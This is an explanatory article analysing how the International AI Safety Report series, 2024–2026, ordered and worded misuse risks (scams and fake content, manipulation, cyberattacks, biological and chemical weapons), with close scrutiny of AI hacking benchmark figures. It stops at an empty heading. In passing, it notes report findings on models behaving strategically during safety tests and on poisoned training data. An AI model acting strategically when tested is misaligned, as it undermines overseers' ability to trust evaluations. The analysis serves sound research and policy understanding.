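# How the International AI Safety Report has ordered cyber, biological, chemical and manipulation risks, 2024–2026

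## The report series and how it assesses risk

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and which techniques reduce that harm. Governments started the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner.

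Between May 2024 and February 2026, Bengio and a changing team of writers published five documents that cover, among other topics, the use of AI to mount cyberattacks, make biological or chemical weapons, or manipulate opinion. No edition formally ranks these dangers. Any claim that one of them has moved up or down is an inference from how the writers arranged and worded the documents, so it helps to know who the writers were and what governments had asked of them.

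### Who writes the reports

The report's mandate is a short statement of 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park, including China and the United States, agreed to support an independent report on the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised a secretariat. Bengio's team was to summarise existing research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for governments, as the inspiration. Every edition has kept to the ban on recommendations. This may be part of why none ranks the risks, since a ranking comes close to telling governments which to deal with first.

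Formal rules followed in February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair picks the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each nation at Bletchley and one from the United Nations, comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still object can ask to have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views". The rules also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves quickly.

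The number of contributing experts has grown from 75 to 96 and then to more than 100. For the latest edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to a group of senior academic advisers, and the writers made the changes they considered appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, and several panel members are government officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content, which is best read as meaning that neither could dictate it.

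The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Each edition also includes a disclaimer that the text should not be taken as the view of any government. So the writers and the Chair decide the order of the topics, and governments have not negotiated it.

### The five documents

The series opened in May 2024 with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version for the AI summit in Seoul. This Interim Report was written in about six months, and the strongest systems it could cover were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

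The first full edition, the 2025 Report, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, explains that after writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results in which a new model, o3, beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It was too late to revise the chapters, so Bengio added a note at the front reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also conceded that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

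That episode showed the weakness of a yearly cycle. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added shorter "Key Updates" between full editions because the field was moving so fast. The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) pages date the two to 15 October and 25 November 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers new capabilities and what they imply for selected risks. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers how developers train models to refuse harmful requests, how they monitor use, and what companies promise in their published safety frameworks. It is useful on whether safeguards work, but it does not reassess each risk individually.

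The second full edition, the 2026 Report, appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence from before December 2025, so the evidence cutoffs of the two full editions are almost exactly a year apart, and neither edition covers events in 2026.

The reports also differ in scope. The 2026 Report covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a separate United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The narrower scope increased the share of sections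 on particular risks that deal with deliberate misuse, from four of thirteen in the 2025 Report to four of eight in the 2026 Report. That share would have risen even without new evidence about misuse.

### Malicious use and uplift

All three full-length editions sort risks into the same three categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause harm, such as having a model write code to break into a hospital's computers. Malfunctions cause harm that no user intended, as when a chatbot invents medical advice or a model accidentally writes insecure code. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, with job losses as the standard example. (The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.) Each kind of malicious use that the reports assess separately,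 such as cyberattacks, is a domain.

The assessment of malicious use relies heavily on the concept of uplift, the extra help that AI gives a malicious actor beyond existing resources such as the internet. Uplift is how much further someone gets with AI and a search engine than the same person would get with the search engine alone. A chatbot that recites a dangerous procedure gives almost no uplift if the procedure is easy to find online, while one with no secret knowledge could give a lot by working out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing. Testing what a model knows is therefore not enough to measure uplift, because the test does not compare how people do with and without AI. The Interim Report already used the term in this comparative sense when discussing biology, and warned that methods for measuring uplift were young and had limitations. In the passages on hacking, the word has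 a looser meaning, little more than making people better at hacking.

### What counts as a bigger risk

The Interim Report also defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues use the same two factors when they write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to their "severity and likelihood".

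The definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The textbook method is to multiply them to get an expected loss, but no edition does this, and most of the numbers do not exist. The 2025 Report notes that reports of harm from AI-made fake content are common but reliable statistics on its frequency are missing, and that much of the research on biological and chemical risk is classified. The editions therefore combine probability and severity in words. For instance, the 2025 Report records that some experts think people losing control of AI systems is implausible, others think it is likely, and a third group thinks it is modestly likely but deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

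Without a formula for ranking risks, "bigger risk" can mean several things. An imaginary country might worry about a rare but catastrophic dam collapse, common but minor bicycle theft, and a refinery fire, which falls somewhere between the two. Ranking them by likelihood puts theft first, ranking them by severity puts the dam collapse first, and ranking them by strength of evidence gives yet another order.

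| Harm | Chance in a year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | 1 in 1,000 | $300 billion | $300 million | Engineering models only; the dam has never failed |
| Refinery fire | 1 in 10 | $5 billion | $500 million | Full inquiries into two past fires |
| Bicycle theft | Certain; about a million thefts | $200 | $200 million | Patchy; most victims never tell the police |

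Ranking the three risks by likelihood gives theft, fire, dam, and ranking them by severity reverses that order. Ranking by strength of evidence gives fire, theft, dam, because investigators have studied the fires closely and nobody has ever seen the dam fail. Multiplying likelihood by severity puts the fire first and the dam second, but this order depends heavily on the engineers' estimate of the dam's chance of collapse. If they are wrong by a factor of ten and the true chance is 1 in 100, the dam's expected loss is $3 billion a year and it moves to the top, while a true chance of 1 in 10,000 would move it to the bottom. Errors of that size are common when estimating the chance of a harm that has never happened.

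Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on malicious use uneven. Some risks are supported by solid empirical evidence, and others only by modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The Interim Report also included some malicious uses for completeness, even though the evidence suggested that they might not be serious at the time.

### Four signals of rank

The order of the chapter, the headline lists, the choice of topics for a Key Update, and the strength of the wording give some indication of how the writers weighed the domains.

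Chapter order is the sequence in which an edition's risk chapter presents the domains. It is the easiest signal to check, and a reordering between editions at least shows that someone decided to change it. But writers may simply start with what readers already know. The order may also reflect the strength of the evidence more than the danger. In the Interim Report's summary, Bengio describes malicious uses as ranging from well-evidenced ones, such as scams, to ones that some experts expect in the coming years, such as the misuse of science, and the chapter follows the same order. If the domains were ordered by evidence, a late place means that the evidence is thin, and the risk could still be very severe. The Key Updates have no risk chapter, so this signal exists only for the three longer editions.

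Every document opens with a headline list, a page or two of main findings. A domain's presence on this list is better evidence of emphasis than its section number, because the list has room for only a small part of the material. But the lists serve different purposes. The 2025 Report lists "key findings", including harms that were already well established, while the 2026 Report lists "key developments" since the previous edition. A harm that was serious in January 2025 and equally serious a year later would belong on the first list but not the second, so its absence from the second would not be evidence that the danger had shrunk.

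Unlike the other signals, selection for a Key Update has a stated criterion. The First Key Update covers risk areas "where substantial new evidence warrants updated assessments". A domain's inclusion therefore shows that the evidence on it had changed since January 2025, but not in which direction. For example, the update covers the labour market but finds that the overall effects of AI on jobs and wages remained limited. A domain that was left out may have been dangerous all along, with nothing new to report. Only the First Key Update provides this signal, because the Second Key Update is about safeguards.

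The last of the four, wording, is the most direct but takes the most work to use. If one edition reports "no strong evidence" of a danger and the next describes documented cases, the assessment has changed, whether or not the section numbers have. The comparison works only if both sentences are about the same thing. Some describe what a model can do in a test, some what criminals have done with it, and some what might happen later. Negative statements need particular care because "no clear evidence of uplift" may mean either that good studies found none or that hardly anyone has looked. A statement that a company's tests "could not rule out" a danger describes the limits of the tests. It is weaker than a finding that the danger exists, though it may be reason enough for a cautious developer to add protections.

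The wording of each report also depends on its lead writers. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both Key Updates and the 2026 Report. A small change in wording between January and October 2025 may therefore reflect new evidence or only the change of writers.

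## The order of the domains in each edition

All three full-length editions cover the malicious-use domains in the same order: fake content and the crimes it is used for, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological weapons, which share a section with chemical weapons from 2025 onward. The headline lists do not follow that order closely, and the First Key Update of October 2025 reverses part of it. The table gives each document's malicious-use headings in order and a shortened version of every point on its headline list.

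| Document | Malicious-use headings, in order | Headline list, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Harm to individuals through fake content; Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; Cyber offence; Dual use science risks | Benefits and present harms (bias, scams, fake media, privacy violations); risks that could emerge (job losses, hacking, biological attacks, loss of control); uncertain pace of progress; limits of technical safeguards; the future depends on human decisions |
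| 2025 Report, January 2025 | Harm to individuals through fake content; Manipulation of public opinion; Cyber offence; Biological and chemical attacks | Capability gains; AI agents; uncertain pace of progress; established harms (scams, sexual imagery made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliability, privacy violations); emerging risks (job losses, hacking, biological attacks, loss of control); immature risk management; acting on thin evidence; open research questions; the future depends on human decisions |
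| First Key Update, October 2025 | Biological risk; Cyber offence and defence | New training techniques; gains in mathematics, coding and science; stronger safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; limited effects on jobs; models that behave strategically during tests |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | None | Layered safeguards; resistance to malicious attacks; open-weight models; poisoned training data; tracing AI-made content; company safety frameworks |
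| 2026 Report, February 2026 | AI-generated content and criminal activity; Influence and manipulation; Cyberattacks; Biological and chemical risks | Capability gains; techniques applied after initial training; fast but uneven adoption; biological weapons; cyberattacks; harder safety testing; more company safety frameworks |

The headings changed more than the order between the full editions. "Dual use science", the 2024 label for research that can serve good or harmful ends, became biological and chemical "attacks" in 2025 and "risks" in 2026. The cyber heading instead moved towards "attacks", changing from "offence" to "cyberattacks". By then criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in live operations, while the concern about biology still rested largely on tests, so the new wording fits the evidence. It may equally reflect the preferences of new lead writers.

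Hacking and biological attacks are listed together in the headline lists of May 2024 and January 2025, with hacking first. In 2026 each has its own point, and biology comes first. Biology had already received slightly more attention in January 2025, when Bengio's only example of the two risks was that a major AI company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Manipulation of opinion isn't named in any of the five lists; the closest phrase is "fake media" in 2024. Chemical weapons appear once, in the October 2025 point about weapons knowledge.

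The table ends in February 2026 because the series appears to have had no new publications since. The Australian Government's page on the Second Key Update, revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates. The United Nations panel's report of July 2026 belongs to a separate series. Its seven subject areas, as listed by Xinhua, include the economy, security, human rights and child safety, but have no equivalent of the four misuse domains.

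### Severity, likelihood or evidence

The risk chapter does not seem to be ordered by severity. The order cannot run from most to least severe, because scams that clone a relative's voice come before biological weapons. It could run from least to most severe, since fake content harms individuals, manipulation works on a whole public, a cyberattack can hit critical national infrastructure, and a biological attack could kill on a large scale. But Bengio suggests a different principle, and the rest of the chapter does not fit a rising scale, since the systemic risks in both 2024 and 2025 begin with job losses and end with copyright infringement.

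Likelihood explains the order better, since a list from most to least likely would start with scams and end with biological attacks, as every full edition does. But such a list is hard to distinguish from one based on evidence, because frequent harms also leave more victims and complaints for researchers to count. The two lists would differ only if a harm were common but hard to see, as manipulation may be. In 2024 Bengio wrote that AI-generated text might already be circulating at scale on social media and that people could not always distinguish it from human writing. If so, manipulation would rank higher by likelihood than by evidence. Reliable figures are missing even for the best-known of these harms, so the comparison can't go much further.

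Of the three explanations, only strength of evidence is directly supported in the text. The Interim Report gives a range from "relatively well-evidenced" scams to the misuse of science, which explains the first and last places in the sequence but not the order in between. In May 2024, manipulation could reasonably have come before cyber. Experiments had found AI systems as persuasive as people in debates, whereas the Interim Report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks.

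The strength of the evidence may explain the order of the misuse domains, but the writers did not order the whole chapter that way. Malfunctions follow the same pattern as misuse. They begin with unreliable products and biased outputs, which are familiar problems, and end with loss of control, which experts broadly agree that current systems could not cause. Systemic risks, however, begin with large-scale effects on jobs, for which evidence was only "gradually emerging" in January 2025, and privacy comes fifth of six even though Bengio counted privacy violations among the well-established harms.

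The 2026 edition kept manipulation ahead of cyber, although the evidence had shifted by then. The writers had grounds to reverse the two, whether they were ordering risks by evidence or by likelihood. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues give harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples of risks that now have "robust empirical evidence". Manipulation seems to belong nearer the risks with weaker support. Their summary reports that AI-written content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that people use it to manipulate others in the real world, but not yet widely. On cyber, it describes criminals and state-associated attackers as actively using AI.

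There are arguments for the old order. "AI-generated media" could include political deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), which would put part of manipulation in the well-evidenced group. Good evidence that AI can find software vulnerabilities is also weaker than good evidence of damage from attacks. But the summary's wording on actual use still favours cyber. It also did in January 2025, when state-sponsored groups were exploring AI to survey their targets and evidence on how common or effective manipulation was remained limited.

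The order across the editions may simply reflect writers' tendency to keep a workable structure they inherit. The thirteen risk sections of the 2025 Report are in the same order as the thirteen in the Interim Report, under slightly different headings. The 2026 Report keeps seven of them in that order and adds one new section at the end. Keeping manipulation next to fake content is also practical because both subjects involve deepfakes and attempts to label AI-made material. Evidence probably shaped the order in 2024. After that, the unchanged order is weak evidence of how the writers weighed the domains, and it reflects almost none of what changed between 2024 and 2026.

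### Why fake content and scams come first

The first domain covers two different kinds of harm, one of which is fraud. Criminals can use language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information, and to tailor each message to its target. The Interim Report explains that AI can increase both the number and quality of scams. A model can hold the early part of a conversation with many possible victims, which helps the fraudster find the promising ones. It can also correct language errors that might alert a spam filter. Voice cloning could let a caller pass as a friend or a trusted authority.

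The domain also covers fake images and recordings of real people. The best-known example is deepfake pornography, which abusers make without the victim's consent and may use for blackmail or against a former partner. The domain also includes child sexual abuse material. By January 2025, its summary had expanded to include psychological abuse and the sabotage of personal and professional reputations.

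These harms come first because they already had victims when the series began, but the data on them are poor. The most striking figure in the Interim Report is a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks", which work by deceiving people, across a sample of email accounts between January and February 2023. ChatGPT was spreading at the time, which suggests a link to AI, but one month's rise in one sample cannot show what caused it. Institutions may also be reluctant to disclose the AI-assisted fraud they face, which makes the true total harder to find. Almost two years after the Interim Report, Bengio and colleagues still found that such harms were well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity were limited.

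The boundary between manipulation and cyber is partly a matter of convention. A phishing email that steals an employee's password may be the first step in a hacking operation. The Interim Report puts phishing under fake content, but its cyber section also names social engineering as a kind of cyber operation that AI can automate and scale. If the Interim Report had put all phishing under cyber, the evidence for cyber risk would have looked much stronger in 2024, and the case for placing cyber after manipulation would have been weaker.

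Scams and fake imagery are prominent in the January 2025 headline list as established harms, but they are absent from the 2026 list of developments and have no section in the First Key Update. The Second Key Update reports that modified open-weight image generators, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter, had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding appears in a passage on safeguards, so readers who look only at the domain headings of the two updates would miss it.

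### The o3 note and the October 2025 reversal

The note that Bengio added to the 2025 Report gives an early hint of why cyber and biology later became more prominent. OpenAI's o3 had done very well on tests including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning) and SWE-bench (real-world software engineering). Bengio acknowledged that its abstract reasoning result was something he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He saw the results as a sign that letting a model use more computing power on each problem could overcome earlier limitations. This makes models more expensive to run, but he pointed to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

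Scams and propaganda depend mainly on fluent text and convincing images, which earlier models could already produce. Better reasoning matters more for code and laboratory science. Bengio wrote that advances in programming and science had already generated more evidence for risks such as cyber and biological attacks, though o3 could also help people defend against malicious use. He wrote that o3 might also affect jobs, loss of control and energy use. The First Key Update, published nine months later, has sections on cyber attacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control. It has no section on energy use, but it adds one on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for ongoing personal relationships.

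The full editions cover every risk within their scope, whereas that update covers only areas with significant new evidence. Whether new evidence counted as significant depended on how much already existed. A handful of new test results could count as a substantial change in biology, where there had been little public evidence, but more cases of scams would do little to alter the assessment because scams were already well established.

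The rule determines which areas the writers included but does not set their order. Strength of evidence cannot explain why biology comes first. Bengio and the writing team describe the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested", and report in the next section that cyber capabilities seen in tests were already having real-world effects. Ordering the risks by likelihood would not put biology first either.

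A simpler reason may be that the biology section follows naturally from the passage before it, where the writers describe the extra safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently applied to new models because of what those models knew about weapons. Severity may also have played a part, since a possible mass-casualty attack can justify precautions before the evidence is complete. But two domains can appear in only two orders, so the reversal alone is weak evidence for any explanation. Alphabetical order also fits most of the sequence, since the sections on biology, cyber, labour and monitoring follow it and only the one on AI companions is out of place.

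Other parts of the same document do not consistently favour biology. Bengio's foreword mentions biological risks, cyber security and oversight of AI systems, in that order. The headline list has a point on weapons knowledge and none on cyber, but the introduction's paragraph on risk areas covers cyber and leaves out biology. The text gives biology slightly more space, with four paragraphs and a chart compared with three paragraphs for cyber.

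That introduction also contains the update's only sentence specifically about manipulation, which cites laboratory studies showing that AI is getting better at influencing human beliefs and decisions. The writers apparently did not think these results needed their own section. The material on AI companions is related because it covers emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs, but it concerns a product's effects on its own users, which can occur without a malicious actor.

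In *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, Bengio again pointed to how fast the field is moving. That explains the timing of the update, but not why it puts biology before cyber.

The Second Key Update has no domain sections, but its opening example is again biological. In the introduction, Bengio uses the same three companies' safeguards to show why work on risk management had become more significant. This example comes from the October update, so it is not independent evidence that biological risk had grown. The headline list is all about defence, and the only attacks it mentions are on AI models themselves, such as planting malicious documents in training data. Similarly, in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said he wanted to give decision-makers clear ways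 to manage and reduce risks.

The 2026 Report uses both orders. Its chapter puts cyber before biology, as in 2024, while its list of seven key developments puts biology fourth and cyber fifth. In that list, Bengio and colleagues write that scientific advances have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons, and that "more evidence has emerged" of AI in real-world cyberattacks. AI use is therefore better documented for cyber, even though biology is listed first. Clare and Prunkl may also have influenced the order, since they led the writing of every document in which biology comes first.

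### The narrower scope of 2026

The four misuse domains also look more prominent in 2026 because the Report dropped many of the sections around them. The 2025 Report has four sections on malicious use, three on malfunctions and six on systemic risks; the 2026 Report has four, two and two. The 2026 Report no longer has separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration or the global divide in AI research. It adds one on risks to human autonomy, such as excessive reliance on AI advice. If it had added that section and kept all the others, malicious use would have made up four of fourteen sections, a slightly smaller share than in 2025.

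In the foreword, Bengio explains that the narrowing followed extensive consultation. The International AI Safety Report also cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments named misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity among the risks that arise at the frontier of AI. Its main argument is that policymakers face the hardest decisions, and a careful review is most useful, where scientific understanding is thinnest. That argument is a little inconsistent with a chapter that still begins with scams, which are among the best-documented harms it covers. The report addresses this by defining emerging risks broadly enough to include some that are already causing documented harm.

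The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) similarly describes the edition as an assessment of capabilities, emerging risks and safeguards for governments about to meet in India. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI news site Transformer, Bengio said, speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, that he becomes more optimistic about international cooperation as evidence of the potential risks builds up. He compared this to how countries have managed nuclear risks.

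Page counts give a rough measure of how much attention each domain received. Each count below runs from the first page of a section to the first page of the next. The shares exclude the general sections at the end of the risk chapters, which cover risk factors in 2024 and open-weight models in 2025.

| Domain | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 5 | 7 |
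| Cyber | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biology (with chemistry from 2025) | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| All malicious use | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of pages on individual risks | 27% | 30% | 51% |

Malicious use takes up 26 pages in both full editions. Its share of the pages on risks rose from 30% to 51% because the space for malfunctions and systemic risks fell from 61 pages to 25. The larger share is therefore not evidence of growing alarm about misuse.

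Within those 26 pages, biology and chemistry lost two pages between 2025 and 2026, and manipulation gained two. The headline lists would lead a reader to expect the opposite, because biology has its own point in 2026 and manipulation has none. A couple of charts could account for a two-page difference, and the 2024 sections are too short to compare. Length is also a poor guide to danger. The longest section on an individual risk in the 2025 Report, at eleven pages, is about the environment, and the 2026 Report omits it.

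## Cyberattacks: from simple hacking tests to use by criminals and states

The cyber sections of the 2025 and 2026 Reports are the same length, but their assessments differ considerably. In May 2024 the writers knew of AI systems that could hack a badly secured website but do little else. By February 2026 they had strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations, though they did not conclude that AI had made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall. They also judged that AI could not yet carry out a long attack reliably without human help. Tests and incidents later in 2026 have made that last judgement out of date.

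### The steps of an attack

A cyberattack usually has many stages. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a shipping company. It begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's computers it can reach from the internet and what software they run. To get in, it might trick an employee into giving up a password, or it might look for a vulnerability (a flaw in the software that an outsider can abuse) and write an exploit (the input or code that takes advantage of the flaw). Once inside one machine, the group tries to gain an administrator's powers, moves on to other machines and stays hidden until it finds the important files. Finally, it copies the files, or locks them with ransomware and demands payment for the key.

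AI can be good at one of these stages and poor at the next. The 2025 Report separates finding flaws in source code, which a model can read, from breaking into a network. An attacker breaking in knows little about the inside of the network and has to explore, test guesses and change plans, and a single wrong character can make an exploit fail.

Length alone makes an attack harder to complete. If an attack takes 32 steps, and an AI system has a 95% chance of getting each step right and no way to recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 98% per step, it rises to 52%. This is only a rough illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a capable attacker can retry. But it shows why good results on single tasks are poor evidence that a system can complete a whole attack, and why a small gain in reliability can greatly improve its chance of doing so.

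### How the assessment changed

The Interim Report found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. In its simple example, a novice gives a language model some security textbooks and points it at a website, and the model tries one attack after another until something works. Models of that period failed at multi-step tasks that needed planning. The report did expect AI to reduce the cost and expertise that attacks require, but most of the evidence for this was about what models might do later.

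By January 2025 the risks were "growing but currently limited". AI systems had managed tasks of low and medium complexity, and teams of AI agents had found some previously unknown flaws, though not complicated ones. State-sponsored groups were using AI to translate technical papers, study published vulnerabilities, research satellite communication protocols, fix scripts and help their malware avoid detection. No published system had broken into a real network on its own, and OpenAI still rated its o1 model as low risk for cyber.

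The First Key Update of October 2025 has a firmer tone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that performance in tests was carrying over into real effects, good and bad. They cited AI companies' reports that state-linked and criminal groups were translating technical material, analysing published vulnerabilities, developing ways to avoid detection and writing code for hacking tools. Most of that list had already appeared in January. The reports of criminal use were new, more companies were reporting, and Europol, the EU's police agency, had described a rise in malicious language models on the open and dark web. So some of the change from "exploring" to "using" reflects more reports of much the same behaviour.

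The 2026 Report describes "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers are actively using AI. It adds that sellers on underground markets now offer ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware, which let less skilled people mount attacks. However, the report could not establish that AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, and nobody had reported a real attack that AI ran from start to finish.

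### What the hacking tests measured

Much of the early evidence comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text. In 2024, models solved few of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level contest tasks. Claude 3 Opus, released in March of that year, solved 10%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved 17.5%. Without guidance, models solved none of the tasks that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

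Results also depend heavily on the contest. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Contest scores can overstate ability if the solutions were in the model's training data. They can also understate the danger, because a near miss counts as a failure even when a person with moderate experience could finish the job.

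The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their progress on its own set of cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. The report's summary starts from early 2024, when the rate was just over 10%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a task intended for experts with more than ten years of experience. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists this result among the main findings.

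These figures are useful because a single body that does not sell the models ran the tests over two years, but they cover only part of an attack. In the tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained setups, using skills such as reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, to express a model's ability as a length of working time. AISI says it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest.

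Models did worse when researchers made the tests more realistic in 2025. *PACEbench* (2025) varied the difficulty of the flaws, the complexity of the network and the presence of defences. Models did well on flaws that most human testers could exploit but badly on harder ones. They struggled in more complex networks, and none could defeat standard defences. *PACEbench* concluded in October 2025 that language models did not yet pose a significant threat as autonomous attackers. Bengio and colleagues took a similar view four months later.

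In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. No contest organiser had planted the flaw, and no solution existed online for the model to memorise. This single find shows that AI can do this kind of work at least sometimes, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails, how many false alarms it raises or how much help it gets from Google's engineers.

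### Where the 79% and 77% figures come from

The most quotable numbers in the series come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The 2025 Report gives a 79% detection rate for o1 and 21% for GPT-4o. The First Key Update reports that one AI system found 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities and patched 61%. The summary at the start of the 2026 cyber section reports that one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and placed in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. These figures describe three different tests, so the similar top scores do not show that AI has made no progress since 2024.

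| Figure | Who achieved it | Task | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% and 21% | o1-preview and GPT-4o, separately | Trigger a planted flaw in one web server, with the flawed code supplied | 14 flaws |
| 77% found, 61% patched | Seven teams' systems, together | Find and fix planted flaws in dozens of software projects | 70 flaws, later corrected to 63 |
| Top 5% | The best AI team | Solve the challenges in a different hacking contest | 403 registered teams |

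The 79% comes from Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024), in *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*. They used one project that DARPA had released after its 2024 semifinal, a modified version of the Nginx web server with 14 planted flaws. For each flaw, they repaired the other 13 and gave the model the files that contained the flaw, the test program that would receive the model's input, and the type of error to cause. The model had up to eight attempts to write an input that triggered the error, and could criticise its own work after each failure. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 11 of the 14 flaws and GPT-4o on 3.

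The model therefore did not have to search for the flaw, which is the hard part of detection in a large program. The sample is also small, so each flaw changes the score by seven percentage points. o1-preview missed three flaws, but on one of them it had begun refusing to help, so the score may slightly understate its ability. The gap between the two models is wide enough to be convincing evidence of progress, but the 79% score applies to little beyond that web server.

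In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems had to search for the flaws themselves. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest using the finalists' code, the organisers' database and interviews. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The scored projects came from real open-source software, including the network tool Wireshark and the file-transfer program curl. Organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past ones, so that they could not have appeared in the models' training data. In some projects the flaw could be anywhere in the code, while in others it was in a recent change.

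DARPA's count covers all seven teams. Together their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which produces the 77% and the 61%. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. (The same page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams had found. It is a share of all 63; the teams patched 80% of those they found.)

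The two later editions overstate the result by crediting one system with the combined work of seven, and understate it by using a percentage that is now too low. The 2026 summary also drops the word "synthetic". The software was real, but the 77% refers to flaws that the organisers had inserted, as the main text of the same section correctly explains. The systems also found some genuine flaws. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

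The ranking against 400 teams can't come from this contest, which had 42 entrants at the start and no human competitors in the final. It matches a result in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), which describes a capture-the-flag event with 403 registered teams. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all teams, but in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. In another event in the same paper, the higher-ranked of two AI agents solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th.

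DARPA (2024) reported that systems in the 2024 semifinal of its contest found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). A year later, those shares rose to 86% and 68%. This is real progress on a similar task, though the flaws were different and the seven finalists had an extra year to improve their systems.

Not all of that success was due to AI. The standard way to look for such flaws is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the final's projects under favourable laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists' systems, most of which combined fuzzing with language models, found 22 that fuzzing alone had missed, so 22 is a better measure of uplift than 54. These 22 flaws were often in recently changed code or needed an input in a complicated format to trigger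 them.

### Evidence from real attacks

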